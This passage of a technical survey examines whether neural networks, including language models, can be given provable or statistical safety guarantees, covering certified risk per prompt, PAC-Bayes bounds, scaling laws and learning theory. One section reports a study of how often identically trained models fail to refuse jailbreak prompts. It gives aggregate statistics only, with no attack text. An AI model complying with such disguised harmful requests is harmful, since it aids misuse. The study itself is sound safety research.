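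| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The method took about two minutes per prompt. On toxic text, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a comparison method that sampled responses, because each sample requires generating a full response and duplicate samples add no information.

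These are proofs about models with billions of weights, but the claims are modest. "Safe" here allows one response in ten to fail. To show that a model fails on a prompt less than one time in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, an average of 22% was still unresolved when the program finished. Responses were at most 32 tokens long, and longer ones take more computation. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and bounded only the answer that followed each one. For two such models, 22% and 49% of the chains that drafted secure code led to answers that the method certified as risky.

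The result also depends on the checker. Checking output against a list of 3,294 leaked addresses is exact. For toxic text, the checker is another neural network, so the proof shows how often the output would pass that network's check but does not account for the checker's mistakes.

### Why one prompt is not all prompts

The tree for one prompt provides no limit for any other prompt, even one that differs by a single word. Changing a word may change every probability in the tree, so the program has to start again. An image classifier's certificate, by contrast, at least covers nearby images.

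Wadhwa and colleagues use random samples to estimate limits on the share of risky prompts in a whole collection. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models. This lower limit is strong evidence of danger, but a safety claim needs an upper limit, which requires counting every open prompt as possibly risky. On toxic text, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts, 54 out of 300, but the number could be as high as 158 if the open ones are included. The researchers also chose the collection, so, as with ordinary testing, its prompts may not resemble those in real use.

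In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for describing such collections and combine it with the tree method. They argue that statistical limits of this kind are the strongest guarantee available for deployed language models, because methods that analyse the weights lose too much precision on models this large and companies do not release the weights of their best models. They also regard isolated failures as inevitable among so many possible prompts. If they are right, better verifiers would not help with the strongest claims, because no sound method can prove that failures never occur when some do.

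The choice of property also limits what can be proved. Some policies, such as requiring that code be secure, are undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every possible output correctly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if a model can produce any possible text, no filter can exactly separate permitted from forbidden outputs under such a policy. A filter can still block every forbidden output, but only if it also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and a fixed limit on output length removes the obstacle in principle. In practice, developers replace "secure" with a rule that a program can check, so the proof covers only that rule.

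### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another approach is to replace the language model with a simpler system that mathematicians already know how to verify, such as a weighted automaton, which has a finite number of states. As it reads each token, it moves between states and multiplies weights. Standard algorithms can compare two automata or check properties of one over strings of any length, which would avoid checking prompts one at a time.

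*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to translate transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, into weighted automata. A transformer's characteristic operation, attention, computes a weighted average over all earlier tokens. The paper rewrites this average as a running calculation that updates after each token. The published formula divides by the total weight twice, which gives the wrong answer even for a single token, but removing the second division fixes this. The method then tabulates the running calculation's output on every pair of strings up to a chosen length, and uses regularities in the table to construct an automaton with a limited number of states.

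The translation covers only a transformer with a single layer that contains nothing but attention, while large language models stack dozens of layers with other operations between them. The automaton is generally an approximation, and its error limit holds only for strings up to a chosen length. The table grows exponentially with that length. With 50,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, it would have about six billion billion entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth has kept them from trying the method on any real transformer, and they suspect that any similar translation would face the same trade-off.

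### Where a proof is easiest to get

Bak and Tran's method and the tree method both work by limiting the situations to a number that a computer can work through, and both need an exactly stated property. The number of weights is not the main obstacle. Bak and Tran's method only runs the network, so it would work on a network of any size with equally few inputs, and the tree method handles a model with 70 billion weights.

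ACAS Xu satisfies both conditions, partly because a conventional solution already existed. The engineers had a complete table of advice and used networks mainly to save memory. Rounding the inputs makes the network behave like a large table. Salay and colleagues advise using conventional programming wherever a function can be fully specified, which would favor a conventional solution here, although Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes did better than the table because they respond smoothly between its entries. Controllers for drones and robots may therefore be the best candidates, because a network can improve on older methods there while the safety requirement is still a distance or a speed.

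Proving that a neural network handles pedestrians or conversation safely over its whole operating range would require a specification of safe behavior, which nobody has been able to write, and a description of every scene or prompt the proof covers.

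## Statistical bounds on the errors of a trained model

Statistical learning theory can be used to derive a limit on how often a network will be wrong on new cases, given a sample of cases of the same kind and a way to score the network's answer to each one. It does not require a specification of safe behaviour or a description of every scene or prompt.

### From training error to error on new cases

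A network's record on its own training examples flatters it, because training chose the weights to fit those examples. A generalisation bound corrects for this by adding a penalty. As Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the drawing of n training cases:

true error ≤ training error + ε(n, δ)

The true error is the average error over the whole distribution that the cases came from, and nobody can observe it directly. The number δ is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. The penalty ε shrinks as n grows and, in most bounds, increases with the network's complexity.

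The simplest penalty comes from counting. Suppose training picks one network from N candidates that existed before anyone drew the sample. A candidate with true error rate p gets all n cases right by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). The probability that at least one such candidate is this lucky is at most N times as large. Setting N·e^(−np) equal to δ gives

p = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

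With one candidate and δ = 0.05, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule for a clean test record. The limit rises with more candidates. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. If the network makes no errors on a million training examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2,200% on its true error rate. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it rules out no possible error rate.

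More refined classical measures have the same problem. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the VC dimension grows with the number of weights and gives trivial bounds for modern language models. Other bounds use the size of the weights instead of their number. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for a network that reads handwritten digits and got an upper bound of about 314 million per cent on its error rate.

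Large networks can also fit training examples with randomly assigned labels. A perfect score on the training examples therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything beyond them.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Counting treats every setting of the weights alike. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let developers favour some settings in advance and pay a smaller penalty if training ends up near them. David McAllester introduced these bounds, and Andreas Maurer tightened the version below. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, it holds for every Q at once:

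kl(r̂, r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of training cases, drawn independently from the distribution that the bound covers.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample, so 0.05 gives 95% confidence.
- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over settings of the weights, which developers must choose without using the sample.
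- Q, the posterior, is the distribution over weights that results from training. The bound concerns a randomised network that draws fresh weights from Q for each answer.
- r̂ is this randomised network's error rate on the training cases, and r is its unknown error rate on new ones.
- KL(Q‖P), the complexity term, is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It measures how far training moved away from the prior, in units called nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.
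- kl(r̂, r) applies the same measure to two error rates. It equals r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)).

The limit is the largest r that satisfies the inequality. If the network makes no training errors, kl(0, r) is −ln(1 − r), and the inequality becomes

r ≤ 1 − e^(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n)

For a million examples and 95% confidence, 2√n/δ is 40,000, and its logarithm is 10.6. The limit then depends only on the complexity term:

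| Evidence, with no errors in a million cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Training record, complexity term of 0 | about 1 in 94,000 |
| Training record, complexity term of 100,000 nats | about 9.5% |
| Held-out test | about 1 in 330,000 |

A complexity term of zero means that Q equals P, so the prior solved the task before training began. Real training has to move the weights. A term of 100,000 nats is still small, about 18 kilobytes of information, whereas the weights of a large language model fill many gigabytes.

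The held-out test gives the lowest limit because it concerns one network that developers fixed before the test. The PAC-Bayes bound must hold for every possible Q, so it contains 10.6 where the test has 3. But the bound lets developers train on all their labelled data.

To certify an error rate of one in a million, developers would need about 12 million training cases without an error even if the complexity term were zero. With a complexity term of 100,000 nats, they would need 100 billion. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. With a complexity term of zero, cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a billion only raises the limit on the error rate from 1 in 94,000 to about 1 in 35,000.

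Like testing, a generalisation bound of this kind cannot certify error rates far below one over the sample size, even with a better formula. A fault that appears once in ten million cases has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. The sample then looks the same whether or not the fault exists, and none of the theorem's assumptions rules the fault out.

The prior P in the PAC-Bayes theorem cannot push the limit below what the sample supports, because P never counts as evidence that the network is safe. The theorem holds for any P, however badly chosen, and a poor choice only makes the complexity term larger. Prior confidence that a program has no faults is a different kind of prior, and it can support a claim that tests alone cannot.

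### Bounds that exclude something

For years nearly all bounds for neural networks were vacuous. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous one in 2017 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, by searching directly for the distribution Q that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound. Their best upper bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the measured error was about 3%.

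Most later work relies on compression. The developer chooses a prior that halves a network's probability for each extra bit in its compressed description. The complexity term is then roughly 0.69 times the size of the compressed file in bits, so a network that compresses to a small file without losing accuracy gets a good bound.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to LLaMA2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, using versions stored at 2 to 4 bits per weight. Earlier bounds had counted each document as one case, but this paper counted each token, which gave 1.2 trillion cases. At 2 bits per weight, the file has about 140 billion bits, and the paper's formula gives a penalty of about a fifth of the full range of the loss. The loss here is an average over tokens, and it is lower when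 the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

More recent bounds for language models are still far from the measured values. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the internal features a model uses instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the paper's bound on the loss is 14.84 bits per token, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits. The bound corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with about 1 in 165 for the measured loss and 1 in 50,000 for guessing evenly among all tokens. With 32,000 calibration tokens instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

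Zhu and colleagues obtained much tighter results in July 2026 by bounding only the last stage of training. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and trained it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. Since they had fixed the base model beforehand, only the update counted towards complexity. They compressed the update in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" version of the model with a fairly large update.
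2. They trained a "student", whose update had very few adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

The random choice of words was another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the choice as a fixed calculation on random numbers drawn separately from the model, so the standard argument applied. They trained on 456,285 mathematics problems, 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions and 2,544,390 database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and higher than the base model's accuracy. For the three tasks other than database queries, the penalty for complexity was 7–8%, which by their formula implies an update of less than a kilobyte.

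The result assumes that the base model did not learn from the same problems, because a prior must not depend on the sample. This is hard to guarantee, since the general-knowledge set includes MMLU, a public collection of exam questions several years older than the model.

All these methods bound the error of a modified network, such as a compressed or randomised one, and the original may behave differently. Bazinet and colleagues close this gap by bounding the error of a simpler surrogate network, then adding an upper bound on how often its answers differ from the original's. This works because if two networks give different answers on 1% of inputs, their error rates differ by at most one percentage point. Measuring how often the answers differ requires new inputs but no labels.

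| Network and task | Guaranteed limit | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits (Bazinet and colleagues) | 1.79% error | 0.50% | 90% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 photographs (Bazinet and colleagues) | 17.36% error | 5.84% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small, next token (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B, next token (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits | 17.97 bits |

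The two image results are the best that Bazinet and colleagues report. Both came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so they depend heavily on held-out testing. Both datasets also have 10,000 test images that nobody trains on. At the same 99% confidence, the measured errors on those images would limit the true error rates to about 0.7% and 6.4%, well below the limits in the table.

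Critics also dispute what a tight compression bound shows. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile such measures are, reports that for image classifiers, most of the bound comes from training errors that compression adds, while the complexity term hardly changes as the training set grows. On this evidence, the bound reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network works. This is a serious problem for a theory of why networks generalise, but it matters less to a developer who deploys the compressed network, because the bound is still valid for that network.

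### What the theorem supplies and what the data supply

The inequality is a theorem of probability that holds for every network and every distribution. Like a verifier's proof, it does not depend on how training produced the weights, so it applies even though no one designed them.

Everything in the bound that is specific to a particular network comes from data. Developers count the training errors and measure the complexity term after training, and they have to repeat both when they retrain. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent, which depends on how people collected them, and mathematics can't confirm it.

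A generalisation bound is more like the 3/n rule, which is also a theorem, than like a predicted melting temperature. The PAC-Bayes theorem gives a bound for a network only after someone has trained it and scored its answers, and it limits only the average of those scores.

### Whether such bounds can explain deep learning

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that vacuous bounds have a deeper cause than loose mathematics that somebody might eventually tighten. Most bounds rest on uniform convergence, a single limit on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every network in some set. The limit applies to the trained network if that network belongs to the set.

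In one experiment, researchers trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. Doubling the training set lowered the test error by about a quarter but raised two well-known error bounds by at least 60%. The bounds rose because they depend on the size of the weights, which grows with the amount of training data. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

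Their proof uses a classifier that is only a weighted sum. Each input has a few signal numbers, which reveal the class, and a very large number of noise numbers, which are random. Training adds up the examples, so the weights store the signal along with the noise of every training example. A positive score means a correct answer. With the constants in the paper, the scores are roughly as follows:

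| Input | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | +32, because it matches its own stored noise | 36 |
| A new example | 4 | near 0, because its noise matches nothing stored | 4 |
| A training example with the sign of its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right but gets the whole reversed training set wrong, even though that set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky samples, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier, so some classifier's reversed set always remains. For that classifier, the gap between true error and error on the reversed set is close to 100%, so the bound is too. This happens even if the bound covers only the classifiers that training would actually produce, all of which are accurate.

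Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it got all of them wrong.

They acknowledged that the argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which also rule out a training error much higher than the true error, and that it does not cover training that deliberately keeps the weights small. They showed that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

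*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replied that the bound need not apply to the learned network directly. The paper applies uniform convergence to a surrogate and uses other methods to limit the difference between the two. In linear regression, for example, the surrogate is the predictor that training would have produced from the same data if the labels had contained no random errors. Bazinet and colleagues later used a surrogate to get usable bounds for real networks, although they measured the difference on data instead of deriving it.

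In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro confirmed that two-sided bounds fail in another regression problem but questioned whether this matters. The predictor that breaks the bound has a high error on a sample it was not fitted to but a low true error, which would not worry a user. A bound that covers only predictors with small weights that fit the training data exactly does explain why the learned predictor works. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), also for linear regression with normally distributed data.

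These replies show that Nagarajan and Kolter did not rule out every use of uniform convergence. But the regression proofs cover models far simpler than deep networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues write that neural networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. They favour theories that accurately predict average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

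This dispute matters less for safety claims than its prominence suggests. If the defenders were entirely right, developers would have tight error bounds for the networks they deploy, but those bounds would still not fall much below one over the sample size.

### What an average over independent cases leaves out

The number n counts independent cases and is easy to overstate. Zhu and colleagues' 2.5 million database queries cover only 16,583 databases, about 150 queries each. For a guarantee that extends to new databases, the independent cases are the databases. The penalty shrinks with the square root of n, so counting databases instead of queries would make it about 12 times larger.

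Lotfi and colleagues derive a bound without assuming that tokens are independent. Given the text so far, each token's surprise differs from its expected value by an amount that averages zero. These differences largely cancel over a long sequence, even if the tokens depend on one another. But the bound covers only fresh draws of the next token in contexts from the training text, so it does not apply to prompts that never appeared there.

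Every bound in this section also limits only the average error rate. Suppose developers prove that a model answers wrongly in at most 1 in 94,000 conversations. If requests for help with nerve agents make up one in a million conversations, the model could comply with every one of them and remain well within the limit. To rule this out, developers would need a separate bound for such requests, based on a large sample of them.

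The loss also has to measure the harm in question. Next-token surprise does not, since learning to predict a dangerous recipe lowers a model's loss on that text. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bound can use a different score from the one used in training. A developer could therefore score each response as 1 if it is dangerous and 0 otherwise, and bound the rate of dangerous responses. That would be a safety claim, but it depends on a checker that reliably recognises dangerous responses. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks in which a program can verify the answer.

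### When use differs from training

A generalisation bound applies to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If people use the model on cases from a different distribution, the bound needs an extra term for the difference between the two.

In the simplest extension, the right answer to each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in the sample, the error rate in use is at most w times the original rate. Suppose requests about nerve agents make up one in a million conversations in the sample but one in ten of an attacker's. Then w is at least 100,000, and a limit of 1 in 94,000 on the original error rate becomes a limit of 106%, which is vacuous. If an attacker invents a wording that could not have appeared in the sample, no finite w exists.

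Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more general bound in 2010:

error in use ≤ error on the sample's distribution + d + λ

The term d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often a pair of networks of the given kind disagrees. Developers can estimate it from inputs without knowing the right answers. For large networks it tends to be close to 1, because a flexible enough kind of network includes pairs that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on the new ones.

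The term λ is the lowest combined error, over both distributions, that any single network of that kind could achieve. It is large when the same input needs different answers in the two settings. For instance, a code word that was harmless when developers collected the sample may later refer to a poison. The inputs could look the same as before, so d would not reflect the change. Measuring λ requires the right answers for cases from actual use, which developers do not have before they release the model.

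Zhu and colleagues extend their generalisation bound to a new distribution for which labelled cases are available. If nobody used those cases to choose the model, the bound is unnecessary, because its complexity term drops out and only the sampling error of an ordinary test remains.

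## Whether laws of training could predict safety

A law of training, unlike a generalisation bound, would let developers predict some property of a network before they train it, as a designer can look up a material's melting temperature.

Simon and colleagues argue that such laws are starting to form a science, which they call learning mechanics. They are encouraged that researchers know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists cannot track every molecule in a gas. Prediction is hard because billions of weights influence one another and because nobody has a simple mathematical description of the data.

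They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become easier to analyse as their size goes to infinity. A few quantities measured on large networks follow simple formulas. Theorists can work out how some hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, should change with a network's size. Finally, networks that differ in layout or data often end up with similar internals.

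### A network that theorists can solve

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the ReLU step. Its layers together compute only a weighted sum, but training it is still complicated because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. If the right answer is s × x, training should bring the product u = ab to s. When both weights start at the same small value and each update is tiny, calculus gives

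du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time. The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half of s at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half-learned a strong pattern (s = 2) by time 1.9 and a weak one (s = 0.5) by time 6.2. If a developer stops training at time 4, the network has learned the strong pattern almost perfectly, but the weak one has reached only a tenth of its full size.

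As Simon and colleagues recount, Andrew Saxe and co-workers showed in 2014 that, with suitable starting weights and inputs, the training of a larger linear network splits into many independent equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data. Theorists can therefore use only the data and the training rule to predict what such a network will learn first, and when. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but nobody has a general solution for their training.

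### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by treating the number of molecules as infinite, and the law still describes the air in a tyre. Theorists likewise treat a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, as infinite.

The result depends on how theorists scale the network's output. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons' contributions, multiplied by 1/√n. Training can change the output by 1 if every contribution shifts by 1/√n in the same direction, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each contribution has to shift by only 0.01. As n approaches infinity, the shift approaches zero, so the neurons keep the behaviour they started with. Researchers call this lazy training. Theorists can then use a known formula for the trained network's predictions to calculate its average error on new data.

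If the multiplier is 1/n instead, each contribution has to shift by 1, so the neurons must adapt to the data. Researchers call this rich training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons was trained to match a network of three. With a small output multiplier, the larger network's weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. With a multiplier 300 times larger, its weights hardly moved, though the error still fell.

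The lazy limit is easy to calculate, but it leaves out how networks learn new internal features and often overstates how many examples they need. It may still matter for safety, because some evidence suggests that language models are close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the later training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A theory of the lazy regime might one day predict what fine-tuning changes, though Simon and colleagues do not claim this.

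### Scaling laws

The best-known empirical law concerns a language model's loss, its average surprise at the next token. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls as a power of the computation C that developers spend on training:

L = a × C^(−b)

Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. Developers measure a and b on small models. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.00 nats per token, and another, trained with 100 times the computation, has a loss of 2.40. The second loss is 0.8 times the first, so b is ln(3.00/2.40)/ln(100), or about 0.048. Another hundredfold increase in computation should reduce the loss to 0.8 × 2.40 = 1.92. The typical probability that the model gives the correct token would rise from about 9% to 15%.

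This prediction depends on the assumed form of the curve. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. If it cannot fall below 1.00, the same two measurements give a prediction of 1.98 instead of 1.92.

No theory can yet reliably derive b from the network's architecture and training data. That alone does not rule out basing safety claims on a scaling law, since Sandia's engineers also rely on a measured melting temperature. The bigger problem is that the loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in a million belongs to a dangerous recipe, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 10 nats to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.00001 nats.

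### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The clearest practical success is in setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. The best value usually falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is usually too high for a large one, and trying many values on the large one is very expensive.

The rich infinite-width limit provides a remedy. Theorists write the learning rate as

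η = η₀ × (width)^c

and find the exponents c, which can differ between kinds of layer, that keep the neurons adapting at a steady pace as width grows. They call the resulting scheme the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. If a layer's exponent is −1, for example, going from width 256 to width 4,096 cuts its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0000625, while η₀ stays the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. With the conventional scheme the best learning rate fell as width increased, and with μP it stayed nearly constant.

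A network with the same depth as a large model but 1/16 the width has roughly 1/256 as many weights, and training it for the same number of steps takes about 1/256 as much compute. A hundred trial runs of the small network would take about 40% as much compute as one run of the large model.

The theorem behind μP is about networks of infinite width. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works on real networks, whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples. They cite evidence that the few statistics that govern the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows.

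A safety version of this method would measure how often a small model misbehaves and use that rate to predict how often a large one will. But testing a model too small to have learned any chemistry cannot show whether a larger one, trained the same way, would explain how to make a nerve agent.

### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a rival approach, singular learning theory, which starts from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Simon and colleagues regard it as having the same goal but using different tools.

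If changing two trained weights by u and v raises the loss by u² + v², the changes that keep this rise below a small number ε form a disc with area πε. If the loss instead rises by (u + v)², an increase in one weight can cancel a decrease in the other, so the changes form a long strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100 times but the strip's only 10 times. The exponent of ε, 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, is the local learning coefficient, λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights work equally well.

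*Patterning* (2026) explains that when several algorithms fit the training data equally well, Bayesian inference, the ideal way to learn from evidence, favours the one with the lowest λ. This might matter for prediction because algorithms that agree on the training data can differ on a new prompt, so safety engineers would like to know which one training will produce. Whether the training that developers actually use shares the Bayesian preference is a separate question.

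Researchers can estimate λ on real networks, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the estimates can capture differences in complexity between models with similar training losses. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports earlier applications to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but also identifies a fault in the standard estimator. The estimator is meant to sample weights near their trained values, but with the usual settings it moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If researchers restrict the movement enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only their starting assumptions.

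Ji and colleagues therefore used a stricter method on Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion weights and 154 saved stages of training. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. They disabled each of the model's 144 components in turn to see how much the predictions depended on it, and measured how steeply the loss rose when they disturbed that component's weights. From one stage to the next, changes in the two measurements had a median correlation of 0.51, but most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Steepness is therefore only a weak guide to when a particular component becomes important.

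### What would play the part of a melting point

Simon and colleagues aim to predict coarse statistics. A melting temperature is also coarse, since it reflects the joint effect of an enormous number of atoms. Yet it supports a claim about one specific event, the weapon firing, because designers built the weapon so that it cannot fire once the capacitor has melted.

A counterpart for networks would be a quantity that the architecture, data and training procedure fix, that developers can measure before training the final model, and that has a known connection to a harmful behaviour. Sharpness, a quantity from learning mechanics defined as the largest curvature of the loss, meets the first two requirements well. If the loss has upward curvature k, an update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηk. When ηk exceeds 2, the distance grows with each step. In experiments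 on three kinds of image network, sharpness climbed to about 2/η during training and stayed there. A developer who chooses a learning rate of 0.01 can thus expect a sharpness near 200.

That result holds for training in which every update uses the whole data set, which is not how developers train language models. Nor does anything connect sharpness to harmful answers. The other quantities fall short in different ways:

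| Quantity | Fixed by the training recipe? | Known before the final run? | Connected to harmful behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Closely, within a family of networks | Yes, from smaller runs | Only as a small part of an average |
| Sharpness | Yes, under whole-data updates | Yes | No known connection |
| Local learning coefficient | Not established | No, researchers estimate it from the weights | No known connection |
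| Rate of answering harmful requests | Partly | No | Yes, directly |

The gap is narrowest for claims that a model cannot do something. A scaling law can predict that a model trained with little computation will be poor at predicting text overall, and a very poor model is unlikely to write workable instructions for a weapon. A safety claim would also have to establish how high the average loss must be before the ability is absent, and allow for users who supply the missing knowledge themselves. The argument would not support safety claims about the large models that cause the most concern, because they predict text well.

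### Networks trained alike can fail differently

Simon and colleagues present evidence that different neural networks develop similar internals, which suggests that networks might be as alike as samples of one alloy. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of different models become more similar as the models improve. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

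For laws of training to predict safety, networks trained the same way have to fail in similar ways. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* with 150 models of a billion weights each. They trained three models on each of 25 recipes for the training data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Every version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 20 times.

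Chang and colleagues compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts succeed against both:

| What two models share | Correlation of failures, prompt by prompt | Same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | not reported |

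Even unrelated models correlate at 0.779, because some prompts are hard for every model to refuse. Sharing the data recipe raises the correlation very little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed with identical starting weights, the resulting models correlated with the originals at only about 0.84, apparently because graphics processors do not perform every calculation identically each time. Even a theory that took the seed as an input would therefore not predict which prompts succeed.

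The overall rate of failure depends more on the recipe. Data accounted for 49% of the variation in this rate between models, the main training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, although the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70% for data). A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. A theory that predicted the recipe's average perfectly would still miss an individual model's rate by about that much. That error is small for a model that fails on a quarter of the prompts, but far too large to support a claim of one failure in a million.

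The automatic judge counted too many failures, 52.8% on average compared with 27.8% after correction by human audit. Human labels on four of the models still showed a clear difference between training runs.

Larger models may vary less between training seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions grew more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller models' never did. But agreement came sooner and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, and most safety claims concern something rare. Further training can also weaken a model's safety training by an amount that depends on the seed. In the most extreme case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, the same further training gave a small model a harmfulness score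 of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Fracture strength may be a better comparison than melting temperature. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about Simon and colleagues' paper, observes that almost anything can behave like a gas, but fracture strength can depend on the details of the specimen. Engineers therefore break many specimens and claim only a strength that nearly all of them exceed. For a network, each specimen is a full training run. Showing at 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs meet a standard takes 59 runs with no failures. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so 59 runs would take almost 900,000 GPU-hours, before any testing.

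### What sceptics say, and the replies

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning has succeeded only recently, that many more researchers now work on it, and that the major sciences also took decades to develop. Another objection is that the structure of the data is what matters, and they agree that a theory of data is needed alongside a theory of training. A third is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They think human experts will probably remain involved, and add that people who oversee AI need a theory they can understand.

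The objection most relevant to safety is that solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. One reply is that a theory of one small part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as scaling laws and μP already are. This is a fair defence of the research. It would also apply to safety if one of these partial theories covered a harmful behaviour, but so far they cover only average loss and how to run training.

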